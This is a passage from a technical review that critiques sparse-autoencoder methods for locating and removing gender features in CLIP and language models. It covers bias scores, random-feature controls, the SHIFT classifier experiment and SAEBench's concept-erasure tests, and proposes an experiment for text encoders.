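5. Rank the remaining features by their average value on the women's captions, and select the highest.

The male feature comes from the same steps with the groups exchanged, so an edit for gender switches off two features in total.

Step 4 only checks whether a feature misses the 90% bar in the other group, not by how much. These four hypothetical features show the consequence:

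| Feature | Fires on women's captions | Fires on men's captions | Candidate for "female"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91% | 89% | yes |
| B | 91% | 2% | yes |
| C | 85% | 0% | no |
| D | 99% | 95% | no |

Feature A is useless as a detector. With equal numbers of captions about women and men, only 51% of the captions it fires on would be about women, and with Cocogender's actual mix only 36% would be. Feature C never fires on captions about men, but it fails the rule. The ranking in step 5 does not correct this, because it ignores a feature's values on the other group. If A averaged 5 on captions about women and 4.9 on captions about men, it would still rank above B with an average of 3 on captions about women.

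The features that An and colleagues selected may well resemble B. The images that most strongly activate the selected image features show people of a single group. But the images that most strongly activate a feature like A could also all show women, and An and colleagues don't report firing rates for the selected features, so the features' precision and recall are unknown.

The choice of threshold is also unclear, because the main experiments use 90% but An and colleagues describe 10% as optimal after testing several values. At 10%, the rule would admit a feature that fires on 11% of women's captions and 9% of men's. The bias scores were mostly stable across thresholds, and switching off one feature per gender worked about as well as switching off all the candidates. An and colleagues conclude that the features neither interfere with nor reinforce each other. The scores would also be stable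 if the features had little effect and another part of the edit caused most of the change in bias.

### What the edit removes

To edit a vector *x*, An and colleagues encode it with the SAE, set the two gender features to zero and decode the result. They then mix this reconstruction with the original:

*x*_edited = *α* · *x̂*_off + (1 − *α*) · *x*

Here *x̂*_off is the reconstruction with the two features off, and *α* is 0.6 in the main experiments. With *e* again standing for the ordinary reconstruction error, *x* − *x̂*, the formula becomes

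*x*_edited = *x* − *α*(*z*_female *d*_female + *z*_male *d*_male) − *αe*

The edit thus subtracts 60% of the gender features' contribution and 60% of what the SAE fails to reconstruct. The second subtraction happens whichever features the researcher selects, even if neither feature fires.

An and colleagues select the text features on captions that describe a man or a woman, then apply the edit to neutral prompts such as "A photo of a CEO". If neither gender feature fires on that prompt, setting both to zero changes nothing, and any effect must come from the reconstruction error. They do not report how often the two features fire on the occupation prompts, which would show whether this is the case.

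### Retrieval results for two versions of CLIP

In the image retrieval test, CLIP encodes a prompt, compares it with face photographs from the FairFace dataset and returns the 1,000 closest matches. Half the photographs show men and half show women, so unbiased retrieval should return about 500 of each. The prompts cover 41 occupations, 29 adjectives and 33 activities in several wordings, plus 25 stereotypes.

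The score, Max Skew, differs from the skew used for generated images. It is usually defined as the natural logarithm of the ratio of the larger group's share to its fair share, here 50%. An and colleagues multiply it by 100. An even split scores 0, and a score of 33.5 corresponds to about 70% of one gender.

| CLIP version and edited encoder | Occupations | Adjectives | Activities | Stereotypes |
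|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, unedited | 33.5 | 21.9 | 19.8 | 32.5 |
| ViT-B/16, text | 16.2 | 7.1 | 14.2 | 8.1 |
| ViT-B/16, image | 21.5 | 14.2 | 20.0 | 18.3 |
| ViT-B/16, both | 19.4 | 11.1 | 18.0 | 10.3 |
| ViT-L/14@336, unedited | 31.5 | 19.9 | 23.2 | 30.0 |
| ViT-L/14@336, text | 27.6 | 16.3 | 26.9 | 21.2 |
| ViT-L/14@336, image | 20.4 | 12.0 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
| ViT-L/14@336, both | 25.1 | 16.2 | 19.9 | 24.2 |

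In ViT-B/16, editing the text encoder halved the score for occupations, equivalent to the larger gender's share falling from about 70% to 59%. Bend-VLM and SANER, two debiasing methods that do not use an SAE, scored lower on occupations (10.2 and 14.5), but the SAE edit did better than either on stereotypes or adjectives.

In ViT-L/14@336, the same edit had much less effect. The majority gender's share fell only from about 69% to 66% for occupations, and rose from about 63% to 65% for activities. This result is more relevant to image generators, because Stable Diffusion 1.x uses the text encoder of ViT-L/14, a close relative of ViT-L/14@336. An and colleagues suggest that the image encoder matters more in a model that processes images at higher resolution. Perhaps the selected text features also capture less of the gender information in the larger encoder.

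In seven of the eight comparisons, editing both encoders gave a score between those for editing each alone, and in the eighth it was worse than either. An and colleagues note that the two effects do not simply add up. CLIP measures similarity by multiplying matching components of the text and image vectors and adding up the products. If an edit leaves 40% of the gender component in one vector, gender contributes 40% as much to the similarity as before, and if it leaves 40% in both, only 16% as much. Editing both encoders should therefore have worked better than editing one if the edits only removed a shared gender component, so that removal cannot be the whole explanation for the lower scores.

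### Random features do almost as well on images

As a control, An and colleagues repeated the edit on ViT-B/16's image encoder but switched off randomly selected features instead of the social neurons.

| Bias measured (Max Skew) | Mixing weight *α* | Random features off | Matching social features off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.6 | 14.1 | 13.9 |
| Gender | 1.0 | 10.6 | 10.5 |
| Age | 0.6 | 95.8 | 83.2 |
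| Age | 1.0 | 90.1 | 72.7 |
| Race | 0.6 | 61.0 | 55.8 |
| Race | 1.0 | 57.6 | 43.5 |

The age and race features clearly outperform random ones, but the gender features hardly do. In the table where An and colleagues vary the mixing weight, the gender bias score is 18.8 without editing. Random features at *α* = 0.6 lower it by 4.7 points, and the gender features lower it by 4.9. About 96% of the reduction therefore occurs without switching off the gender features. Most of it probably comes from replacing part of the vector with an imperfect reconstruction.

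An and colleagues nevertheless conclude that switching off the targeted features "consistently yields significantly lower bias scores" than switching off random ones. They support this with the result for age, where the difference is 17.4 points, but the difference for gender is 0.1 to 0.2 points.

Switching off the age features at *α* = 1 also lowered gender bias, to 9.2, which is further than switching off the gender features did. An and colleagues attribute this to ten of the 25 age features also favouring one gender. But in a separate comparison, gender, age and race features reduced gender bias by almost the same amount (8.0%, 8.1% and 7.9%). The choice of features also made no difference in InternVL2-8B, a model that answers questions about images. At *α* = 1, its accuracy on questions that test for gender bias rose from 83.83% to 87.87% whether An and colleagues switched off gender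 features or age features. Its accuracy on questions about age was 48.51% in both cases. These identical results could also mean that one table repeats the other by mistake.

The evidence for the text encoder is more favourable. An and colleagues report that editing the gender features reduced gender bias and had almost no effect on other attributes such as age, which a general disturbance would probably also affect. However, the SAE's training captions all describe a man or a woman, so its reconstruction of a neutral prompt may change gender more than age even with no feature switched off. They tabulate scores for random features only for the image encoder, and they do not report an edit that uses the reconstruction alone for either encoder. Running that edit on the occupation prompts would show how much of the fall from 33.5 to 16.2 is due to the two features.

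Varying the mixing weight gives a further reason for caution about the text result:

| Mixing weight *α* | Max Skew, text encoder edited | Object recognition, text encoder edited |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 16.7 | 99.1% |
| 0.2 | 12.8 | 99.0% |
| 0.4 | 8.7 | 99.1% |
| 0.6 | 7.1 | 98.5% |
| 0.8 | 9.2 | 96.3% |
| 1.0 | 13.2 | 87.8% |

Removing the features completely worked less well than removing 60% of them. Full removal may overshoot and favour the other gender, but neither Max Skew nor the skew of generated images can show this. The poorer reconstruction may also introduce new bias. An and colleagues chose *α* = 0.6 from these results, so the main scores come from a setting tuned on the same kind of test.

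The first row is also inconsistent with the main comparison. At *α* = 0 the edit does nothing, so the score of 16.7 should equal that of unedited CLIP, which scored 21.9 for adjectives there. The 7.1 at *α* = 0.6 does match the main comparison's result for adjectives. If 16.7 is the right baseline, the edit reduced bias for adjectives by 9.6 points instead of 14.8.

### Gender information that stays behind

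An and colleagues also come close to testing whether a few features hold most of the gender information, by measuring how accurately a classifier can predict a person's gender from the edited vectors. Accuracy was 95.9% on the original vectors, 95.2% on the mixed ones and 92.7% on the SAE's output alone. If two features held most of the gender information, accuracy should have fallen much closer to 50%. The test presumably concerns the image encoder, because it also covers age and race, for which only the face images have labels.

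An and colleagues acknowledge that biased signals may remain, and suggest that these come from different sets of features in different samples. This is nearly the opposite of localisation in a single feature. They also argue mathematically that no single direction can consistently separate the groups in the SAE's output. The SAE applies a different linear map for each set of active features, and their argument requires a separating direction to give the same result under every map. That is a much stricter condition than classification, which only requires men and women to fall on opposite sides of a boundary. If their classifier is linear, its 92.7% accuracy shows that one direction still separates most of the cases.

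### Other datasets and generated images

The lower bias scores partly carry over to other photographs. On two other image collections, PATA and PAIRS, the average Max Skew of ViT-B/16 fell from 18.2 to 12.1. For occupations it fell from 19.9 to 13.3 on PATA and from 22.4 to 19.5 on PAIRS, but for activities on PATA it rose from 10.2 to 11.9. An and colleagues take the overall fall as proof that the features represent universal demographic concepts. Given the random-feature results, another possible explanation is that imperfect reconstruction lowers the scores on new photographs too.

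The features depend on the SAE's training data. When the SAE was trained on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, a "female" feature also responded to hairstyle. When it was trained on *Bias in Bios*, a "male" feature also responded to "practice", perhaps because biographies of physicians and attorneys often mention a practice. This is only one example, but Wu and colleagues use the same text for their SAE, and the feature resembles the mixed features that a reconstruction loss can favour when gender and occupation occur together.

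An and colleagues' test of the text encoder generates no images, so applying these results to generated images requires an inference. Retrieval uses only the last layer's EOS state, so the edit does not change the word and padding states that a denoiser also receives. Features learned at the last layer may also not fit the states that Wu and colleagues use, which come from the next-to-last layer.

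The retrieval test also cannot show whether the edit preserves the occupation. The FairFace images are cropped faces, with few uniforms or workplaces that could identify a nurse or a mechanic. The check on general ability uses ten easily recognised kinds of object, so an edit that made "nurse" mean little more than "person" could lower Max Skew and still pass it.

### Gender features in other SAEs for CLIP

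Other teams have found features related to gender in CLIP, mostly in the image encoder, so their results are indirect evidence about prompts. Many of these features represent an attribute that is more common in one gender rather than gender itself.

In *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) introduced an SAE that learns to rebuild each vector at several levels of sparsity at once. They name a feature by comparing its direction with CLIP's vectors for single words. A name is valid if its cosine similarity with the feature exceeds 0.42 and is at least twice that of the second-best word. In one SAE, 140 of the 6,144 features (about 2%) had valid names. A feature for "woman in uniform" would probably not have a valid name, because no single word describes it.

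They then trained a gender classifier on CLIP's vectors for celebrity photographs and raised the activations of individual features. "Bearded" moved the classifier's output towards "male", "blonde" moved it towards "female", and "glasses" moved it slightly towards "male". The paper demonstrates this on one photograph of a woman and one of a man, and supports it with statistics over the dataset. The experiment shows which attributes the classifier associates with gender. As a detector of men, "bearded" would have high precision but poor recall, because it would miss every clean-shaven man.

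Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that removing a gender feature can remove more than gender because SAEs on CLIP learn composite features, "human + male" and "human + female", rather than pure "male" and "female" ones. Such a feature can be an excellent detector of women, firing only on them, but deleting it also deletes information about people in general.

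Their experiment uses an SAE with 16,384 features, trained on about 37 million images. They select the 16 features whose values differ most between photographs of men and women, then remove gender in two ways. The first subtracts what the 16 features contribute. The second combines the features into one axis, with positive weights for one gender and negative weights for the other, and removes only that axis. In a simplified case where "human + male" is (1, 1) and "human + female" is (1, −1), subtracting the second from the first gives (0, 2), which cancels the human part and leaves only gender.

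| Edit to the image vectors | Gender imbalance in retrieval (lower is better) | Hair-colour recognition, worst group (0.5 = chance) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.114 | 0.755 |
| Subtract the 16 features | 0.061 | 0.528 |
| Remove one male–female axis | 0.079 | 0.752 |

Subtracting the features reduced gender imbalance the most but almost destroyed the ability to recognise hair colour in the worst-affected group. The single axis preserved that ability and still removed about a third of the imbalance. This fits the explanation based on composite features, but a simpler possibility is that some of the 16 selected features represent hair colour directly, since blonde hair is more common among the women in these photographs. Inspecting the features would distinguish the two explanations.

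The selection method also changed the outcome, and its effect depended on the dataset. When Bărbălau and colleagues used a linear probe to choose the 16 features, subtracting them raised the imbalance to 0.260, more than twice the original value. On the FairFace photographs, the same method lowered the imbalance from 0.130 to 0.057.

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, found that suppressing features for blonde hair in CLIP's image encoder improved gender classification. Hair colour and gender are therefore separate enough that removing one can leave the other detectable. In this and two other tests of separating attributes, suppression worked best in the middle layers, so the last layer, where An and colleagues applied their SAE, may not be the best place to look for separate features. They also found that most features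 had little specific effect when steered. In a late layer, only 1,322 of 12,000 features passed their threshold for steerability.

A further study, *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2025), includes captions as well as images. It trained a single SAE on the outputs of both CLIP encoders and sorted the features by whether images or texts activated them more strongly. It then removed whole groups of features and measured the change in gender classification.

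| Features removed | Change for women | Change for men |
|---|---|---|
| Image-dominated features, from images | 17.65% | 5.64% |
| Text-dominated features, from captions | 7.27% | 28.67% |

Yan and colleagues conclude that CLIP represents women mainly through visual features and men mainly through textual ones. Their comparison changes both the input and the features, so it cannot fully separate their effects. It does suggest that an SAE's dictionary may not represent "female" and "male" symmetrically. If so, a search for one feature per gender, using the same threshold, could find a feature that detects men in captions well and another that detects women poorly.

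Dictionary size could affect such a search too. *SEM* (2026) uses SAEs with 16,384 features for the same two versions of CLIP, two to four times as many features as An and colleagues use. If a larger dictionary splits a general "female" feature into narrow ones for brides, mothers and female athletes, none of them would reach the 90% threshold.

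## Separating gender from occupation

An and colleagues choose gender features by comparing all captions about women with all captions about men. Because men and women often hold different jobs, this comparison can select a feature that represents an occupation rather than gender.

### An occupation feature that looks like a gender feature

Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of nurses and surgeons, and one feature is 1 for every nurse and 0 for every surgeon.

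| Biographies | Women | Men | Feature's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 nurses | 90 | 10 | 1 |
| 100 surgeons | 15 | 85 | 0 |

The feature's mean is 90/105 = 0.86 among women and 10/95 = 0.11 among men. Guessing "woman" when it fires and "man" otherwise would be right for 175 of the 200 people. But within each occupation the feature has the same value for men and women, so it gives no information about gender beyond what the occupation gives. If 95% of the nurses and 5% of the surgeons were women, the feature would fire on 95% of women's texts and 5% of men's, and would qualify as a candidate "female" feature under An and colleagues' 90% rule.

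The same error can occur in a search for occupation features. In this dataset, a feature that fires on every woman and no man would identify nurses with 87.5% accuracy, although it does not represent nursing.

A formula separates the two sources of the difference. For each occupation *P*, let *f_P* and *m_P* be the feature's mean among women and men in that occupation, and let *w_P* and *v_P* be the shares of all women and all men who work in it. Then

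mean among women − mean among men = Σ *w_P*(*f_P* − *m_P*) + Σ (*w_P* − *v_P*)*m_P*

The first sum compares men and women in the same occupation, and the second reflects the different jobs they hold. For the nurse feature, the first sum is zero and the second is 0.86 − 0.11 = 0.75, which is the whole difference.

The second sum can also hide gender information. Suppose a feature has the value 1 for male surgeons, 1.3 for female surgeons, 0 for male nurses and 0.3 for female nurses. It is 0.3 higher for women in both occupations, but its overall mean is 0.44 among women and 0.89 among men. It would therefore be labelled a male feature if all women were compared with all men.

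Comparing men and women within each occupation removes the second sum, as do Wu and colleagues' per-occupation directions. Other differences between the two groups can remain. If 30% of female nurses and 10% of male nurses in a dataset work with children, a "children" feature will have a higher mean for the women, even if it has the same value for men and women in the same specialism. Differences in workplace or writing style can cause the same problem.

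Deleting gender words from biographies does not separate gender from occupation. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted each person's first name and 11 words such as "she", "his" and "mrs", which left in words such as "mother" and "husband" and phrases such as "women's health". They then examined a classifier's attention weights to see which of the remaining words acted as proxies for gender.

Matched prompts control for these differences better. "A woman who works as a nurse" and "a man who works as a nurse" differ in one word, so specialism, workplace and style cannot explain a difference in how a feature responds to them. A feature that responds to that word in the same way for nurses, surgeons and mechanics probably represents gender, while one that responds to it only for nurses may represent "female nurse".

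### Stated and implied gender

A text can state gender through a name, a pronoun or a word such as "woman". An occupation word can also imply gender by association, as when a generator draws women for "a nurse". Audits of neutral prompts measure implied gender, while matched prompts and biographies mostly give information about stated gender.

The difference matters for any method that subtracts men's texts from women's. In a simplified model, let *o* be the part of a token state that represents nursing, *h* the part that links nursing to women, and *g* the part that represents stated gender.

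| Text | State |
|---|---|
| a female nurse | *o* + *h* + *g* |
| a male nurse | *o* + *h* − *g* |
| a nurse | *o* + *h* |

Subtracting the representation of "male nurse" from that of "female nurse" gives 2*g*. The association *h*, which makes a neutral prompt produce women, is in both and cancels. An edit along *g* can still work if *h* points in a similar direction. For example, if *h* = 0.3*g*, subtracting 0.3*g* from the neutral prompt's representation removes *h* exactly, but if *h* is perpendicular to *g*, no edit along *g* will remove it.

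An SAE trained on biographies with pronouns may therefore have no feature for implied gender. Stated gender *g* varies among nurses, so a feature for it reduces reconstruction error. The gender association *h* is the same for every nurse, so the SAE can include it in the direction of its "nurse" feature and represent *o* + *h* with one active feature instead of two. A "female" feature learned from "she" and "her" could then stay at zero on "a nurse".

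Short neutral prompts about many occupations might be better training text than biographies. If nurses, receptionists and secretaries share much of the same *h*, a single feature for it could help reconstruct all three.

### Removing gender from an occupation classifier

The best controlled evidence on separating gender from occupation comes from a language model. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained an occupation classifier on data in which gender and occupation were perfectly correlated, then tried to remove the classifier's reliance on gender by deleting SAE features. They call this method SHIFT.

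They used Pythia-70M, a small language model with about 70 million parameters, and trained SAEs on several components of every layer. The biographies came from the same collection that Wu and colleagues used. The training set contained only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could succeed by recognising either gender or occupation. The test set contained equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

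The method has four steps.

1. Train a linear classifier on the model's internal states for the male professors and female nurses.
2. Estimate how much setting each SAE feature to zero would change the classifier's performance on this training data, and keep the features with large effects. There were 67.
3. Inspect the texts that activate each feature most strongly and the words whose predicted probability changes most when it is removed. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to the occupation, including some that promoted words associated with women.
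4. Set those 55 features to zero. As an option, train the classifier further on the same biased data.

The table shows results on the balanced set, whose labels no step uses. "Match with gender" is the share of predictions that match the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female, so a classifier that ignores gender should score about 50%.

| Classifier | Occupation accuracy | Match with gender | Accuracy in worst of the four groups |
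|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept Bottleneck Probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons chosen using balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features chosen using balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

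Because the four groups are equal in size, the first two columns also determine the accuracy for people who fit the stereotype and for those who do not. The original classifier was right for 99% of male professors and female nurses, but only about 24% of female professors and male nurses. After the 55 features were removed, these figures were about 92% and 84%.

Concept Bottleneck Probing, the main alternative to SHIFT, classifies a text only by how close its representation is to a list of chosen concepts. It reduced the reliance on gender less than SHIFT did. Choosing neurons did much worse, even though it used balanced labels. Marks and colleagues abandoned a version of SHIFT that used neurons because they could interpret almost none of the neurons.

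Choosing features by human judgement gave the same occupation accuracy as choosing them with balanced labels. SHIFT's apparent advantage in the worst-performing group is less certain, because the published figures for label-based selection are inconsistent. With groups of equal size, they would require an accuracy above 100% in one of the other groups.

This is stronger evidence than a fall in a bias score alone. General damage to the states would push both occupation accuracy and the match with gender towards 50%, but occupation accuracy rose by 27 points. The classifier also did not return to using gender during further training, even though gender still predicted every label in the biased training data. The edit had probably left gender harder to read from the states than occupation.

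The experiment took 55 deletions, so it does not show that gender occupies a single feature. Some of the deleted features may represent the same concept at successive layers, however, and some may be unrelated to gender. The experiment also tests stated gender much better than implied gender. If the model's "nurse" representation includes an association with women, that association helps the classifier recognise nurses of either gender, so the test gives no reason to remove it.

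Two later studies reached similar results with other features. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated SHIFT with SAEs specialised for rare concepts and raised occupation accuracy from 88.5% to 90.2%. The additional features captured some relevant information that the general SAEs had left in their reconstruction error. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) selected features with a faster method and ran the test on three language models. The method matched or slightly exceeded SHIFT's occupation accuracy with fewer features, and agreement with gender stayed near 50%, so the separation is not limited to one small model.

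### The automated test and its scores

SHIFT requires a person to read dozens of features. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) automated this step with a language model that classified each feature as related or unrelated to the occupation. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) stopped using the language model and included the test in a general benchmark for SAEs as Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR).

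SCR uses four pairs of occupations: professor and nurse, architect and journalist, surgeon and psychologist, and attorney and teacher. It also uses four pairs of product categories from Amazon reviews, with positive or negative sentiment in place of gender. For the biographies, the procedure trains one probe on biased data and another to predict gender, then sets to zero the features that contribute most to the gender probe. The number of deleted features ranges from 5 to 500. The score is

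*S* = (*A*_edited − *A*_biased) / (*A*_balanced − *A*_biased)

where each *A* is an occupation accuracy on balanced data: after the deletion, before it, and for a probe trained without the bias. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means the deletion removed the whole handicap. By this formula, Marks and colleagues' result is (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86 without further training and 1.00 with it.

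Unlike An and colleagues' edit, SCR adds the SAE's original reconstruction error back after deleting features. This prevents poor reconstruction from being mistaken for successful removal of gender, but any gender information the SAE failed to capture also stays in the vector.

Scores on a larger model are much lower. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested a widely used SAE with about 65,000 features, trained on the middle layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B. Removing 10 features gave a score of 0.174 and removing 500 gave 0.351, so even 500 deletions recovered only about a third of the lost accuracy. These scores are only loosely comparable with those of Marks and colleagues, because they also cover product reviews and the features were selected automatically. Still, they do not support the idea that a handful of features usually contains all the gender information.

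Karvonen and colleagues compared more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs, whose nested loss favours broad features early in the dictionary, had the best SCR scores at ordinary sparsity. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) designed this loss in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, partly to stop SAEs merging independent concepts that occur together, such as a colour and a shape. Most other designs did worse on SCR as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, even when Karvonen and colleagues allowed for the number of features removed. They suspect larger dictionaries split general features into narrower ones. The Matryoshka advantage did not appear in the smaller Pythia-160M, which may represent occupations and demographics less robustly.

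*Aligned Training* (2026) reports a later method that improved SCR scores at every sparsity level on Pythia-160M. On Gemma-2-2B, the method scored slightly worse than standard training when few features were active and better when more were active.

Chanin's audit casts doubt on such rankings. He trained SAEs on artificial data with known features to check whether better SAEs received better scores. With 10 features deleted, the SCR score rose with dictionary quality (a rank correlation of 0.65), but with 500 deleted it fell (−0.64). Even with 10 deletions, a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of 35 trained ones. A possible reason is that SCR removes a fixed number of features. If gender occupies exactly one feature, deleting ten also removes nine that encode something else.

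Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR to evaluate SAEs. His criticism applies less to Marks and colleagues' result, because they measured the accuracy of one edited classifier directly and did not rank dictionaries. But it means that a higher SCR score is weak evidence that an SAE separates gender from occupation better.

### Whether occupations have their own features

None of these studies shows that a language model has one feature per occupation. In Marks and colleagues' experiment, the 12 features that remained after the deletions together distinguished just two occupations. These features come from different parts of the network, so they may represent fewer than 12 distinct concepts.

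SAEBench includes a more direct test, Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP). For biographies, it trains a separate probe to recognise each of five occupations: accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker. It then deletes the features most important to one probe and measures how much more accuracy that probe loses than the others. If "dentist" had its own feature, deleting it should make the dentist probe much less accurate and have little effect on the attorney probe.

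Chanin found that deleting 50 of the Gemma SAE's features lowered the intended probe's accuracy by only 9.4 percentage points more than that of the other probes, averaged over occupations and product categories. Deleting 500 features gave a difference of 34.5 points. This suggests that such categories are spread over many features, but the evidence is weak. Chanin found that TPP scores fell as SAEs trained for longer, and Karvonen and colleagues obtained higher TPP scores from a language model with random weights than from a trained one.

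Sparse probing, which Chanin considers more reliable, trains a classifier on only the best one or few features. On the same SAE, average accuracy was 72.2% with one feature and 85.2% with five, so one feature is often not enough to recognise a category. These averages do not measure how well a single feature identifies a nurse, because the tasks cover languages, programming languages, news topics and product reviews as well as occupations.

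An SAE's code can contain all the information about a category even when no single feature represents it. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains why with a simplified, linear autoencoder. If feature 1 represents "nurse" and feature 2 represents "outdoors", rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives two new features that each respond to a mixture of the two concepts. The reconstruction stays the same, and a probe that reads both features still identifies nurses perfectly, but a probe that reads only one does worse.

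Gupte and colleagues observed a similar pattern in Pythia-160M after training it for five generations on its own output. Once they adapted the SAE to the changed model, probes on the whole code regained their accuracy, but probes limited to a few features remained less accurate. Good reconstruction and an accurate probe on the whole code are therefore not enough to show that an SAE has a separate "nurse" feature.

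Some features may represent a field of work that several occupations share. *Beyond Job Titles* (2026) trained SAEs on vectors that summarise job advertisements. In one check, five of eight proposed feature labels passed, including "healthcare", "transportation" and "sports". A "healthcare" feature would presumably respond to advertisements for both nurses and surgeons.

The number of active features, *k*, also mattered. With *k* = 8 and a dictionary of 1,024 features, 79 features reappeared across training runs that started from different random values. In a separate experiment with the same dictionary size, only 11 reappeared at *k* = 32 and none at *k* = 64. Wu and colleagues use *k* = 32 or 64, though with far larger dictionaries. Anyone who finds a "nurse" feature in a text encoder should therefore check that it reappears when the SAE is retrained.

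Many occupations correlate strongly with gender, which also makes the two harder to separate. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) varied how often artificial features occurred together. As the correlation rose, most SAEs reconstructed the data better, but probes on their codes became less accurate. The better reconstruction fits earlier evidence that SAEs mix correlated features.

### The missing experiment in text encoders

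No published study appears to have tested whether an image generator's text encoder has one feature per occupation, several, or features shared between occupations. The closest result for CLIP is from Joseph and colleagues, who separated hair colour from gender in the image encoder, not the text encoder.

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a dataset for language models, is a useful template. It includes 799 occupations, each with four attributes: duties, industry, work location and gender bias. The gender-bias attribute describes the gender implied by the occupation itself.

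The test transfers a feature's value from one prompt to another. For example, a researcher could replace a candidate gender feature's value on "nurse" with its value on "mechanic". The model should then associate the nurse with men but still place the nurse in a hospital. The "cause" score measures how often the intended attribute changes, and the "isolation" score measures how often the other attributes stay the same. The average of the two is high only if edits usually change the intended attribute and leave the others unchanged.

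An experiment on a text encoder could start with prompts for about 30 occupations in 20 wordings, each with "a woman", "a man" and "a person", for 1,800 prompts. In CLIP, the gender word should come before the occupation so that both can affect the occupation word's state. The researcher would train the SAE on all tokens of varied captions, with men and women equally common in each occupation, and record each feature's activation at both the occupation word and the EOS token. SAEBench ignores end tokens, which would discard CLIP's summary of the prompt.

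The table shows idealised values for five kinds of feature:

| Feature | Female nurse | Male nurse | Female surgeon | Male surgeon | Nurse | Surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stated female gender | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| stated and implied female gender | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| nurse | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| medical work | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| female nurse | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

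Prompts about mechanics and teachers would show whether a feature responds to medical work or to people in general. The researcher would select features using half of the wordings and occupations, then test them on the rest to see whether a gender feature also works for new occupations. For occupation features, the researcher would compare probes that use one feature, five features and the whole code. If the one-feature probe detected nurses of both genders almost as well as the probe on the whole code, "nurse" would pass the detection test.

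The next step would be to repeat SHIFT on the encoder. A probe trained only on female nurses and male surgeons would learn both gender and occupation. The researcher would then delete the candidate gender features, keep the reconstruction error, and test the probe on all four combinations of gender and occupation. As a control, the researcher would delete the same number of random features with similar activity.

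Finally, the researcher would generate images from the neutral prompts and compare the share of women in each occupation's images with the value of the candidate gender features. If those features rose with the share of women, and deleting them made the images more balanced, they would represent implied as well as stated gender. If they stayed at zero while the generator drew nearly every nurse as a woman, the association between nurses and women would have to lie in other features, in the part of the state that the SAE cannot reconstruct, or in the denoiser.

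## Where in the generator the gender of the person is decided

A text encoder has no random step, so it converts "a photo of a nurse" into the same token states every time. Yet one starting noise can lead to an image of a woman and another to an image of a man. When the prompt leaves gender open, the encoder can therefore set only the probability of each gender, not the gender of an individual figure. A feature in the encoder can localise only the encoder's contribution to the image's gender.

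### Gender in the encoder's output

Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023), in *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, looked for a gender default in three versions of Stable Diffusion. They replaced "person" or "people" in 418 captions with "woman" or "man" (or the plural), then generated images from the neutral and the two gendered wordings of each caption, using the same starting noise. They measured the cosine similarity between the neutral wording and each gendered one, first in the text encoder's output and then in the denoiser's final state.

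| Stable Diffusion version | Encoder, neutral–feminine | Encoder, neutral–masculine | Denoiser, neutral–feminine | Denoiser, neutral–masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.770 | 0.798 |
| 2.0 | 0.980 | 0.982 | 0.767 | 0.790 |
| 2.1 | 0.980 | 0.982 | 0.755 | 0.782 |

The neutral version is closer to the masculine one in every row, but the size of the gap in the encoder does not predict its size after denoising. The encoder gap is 0.022 in version 1.4 and 0.002 in the two later versions, while the denoiser gap stays between 0.023 and 0.028. Either the later denoisers amplify a small difference, or cosine similarity over the whole text vector is a poor measure of what the denoiser responds to.

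These captions test the default for "person", which need not match the default for an occupation. Stable Diffusion draws nearly all nurses as women even though "person" lies closer to "man". Wu, Nakashima and Garcia also compared the objects in images for 811 sentences about professions. In version 1.4, the objects in the neutral images were again more similar to those in the masculine images (0.374) than to those in the feminine ones (0.350).

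Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, studied occupations without a denoiser. They started from an image of random noise and adjusted its pixels until CLIP's image encoder gave a vector as close as possible to the prompt's text vector. Random shifts, colour changes and added noise during the 3,400 steps favoured recognisable pictures over meaningless patterns. They made 100 images per prompt and used a second CLIP model to classify each as showing a man or a woman.

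| Prompt | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| A successful student in university | 98 | 2 |
| A nurse in the pediatric ward | 0 | 100 |
| A midwife in the delivery room | 0 | 100 |
| A mechanic in the busy auto repair shop | 97 | 3 |
| A firefighter at the scene of a blazing fire | 99 | 1 |

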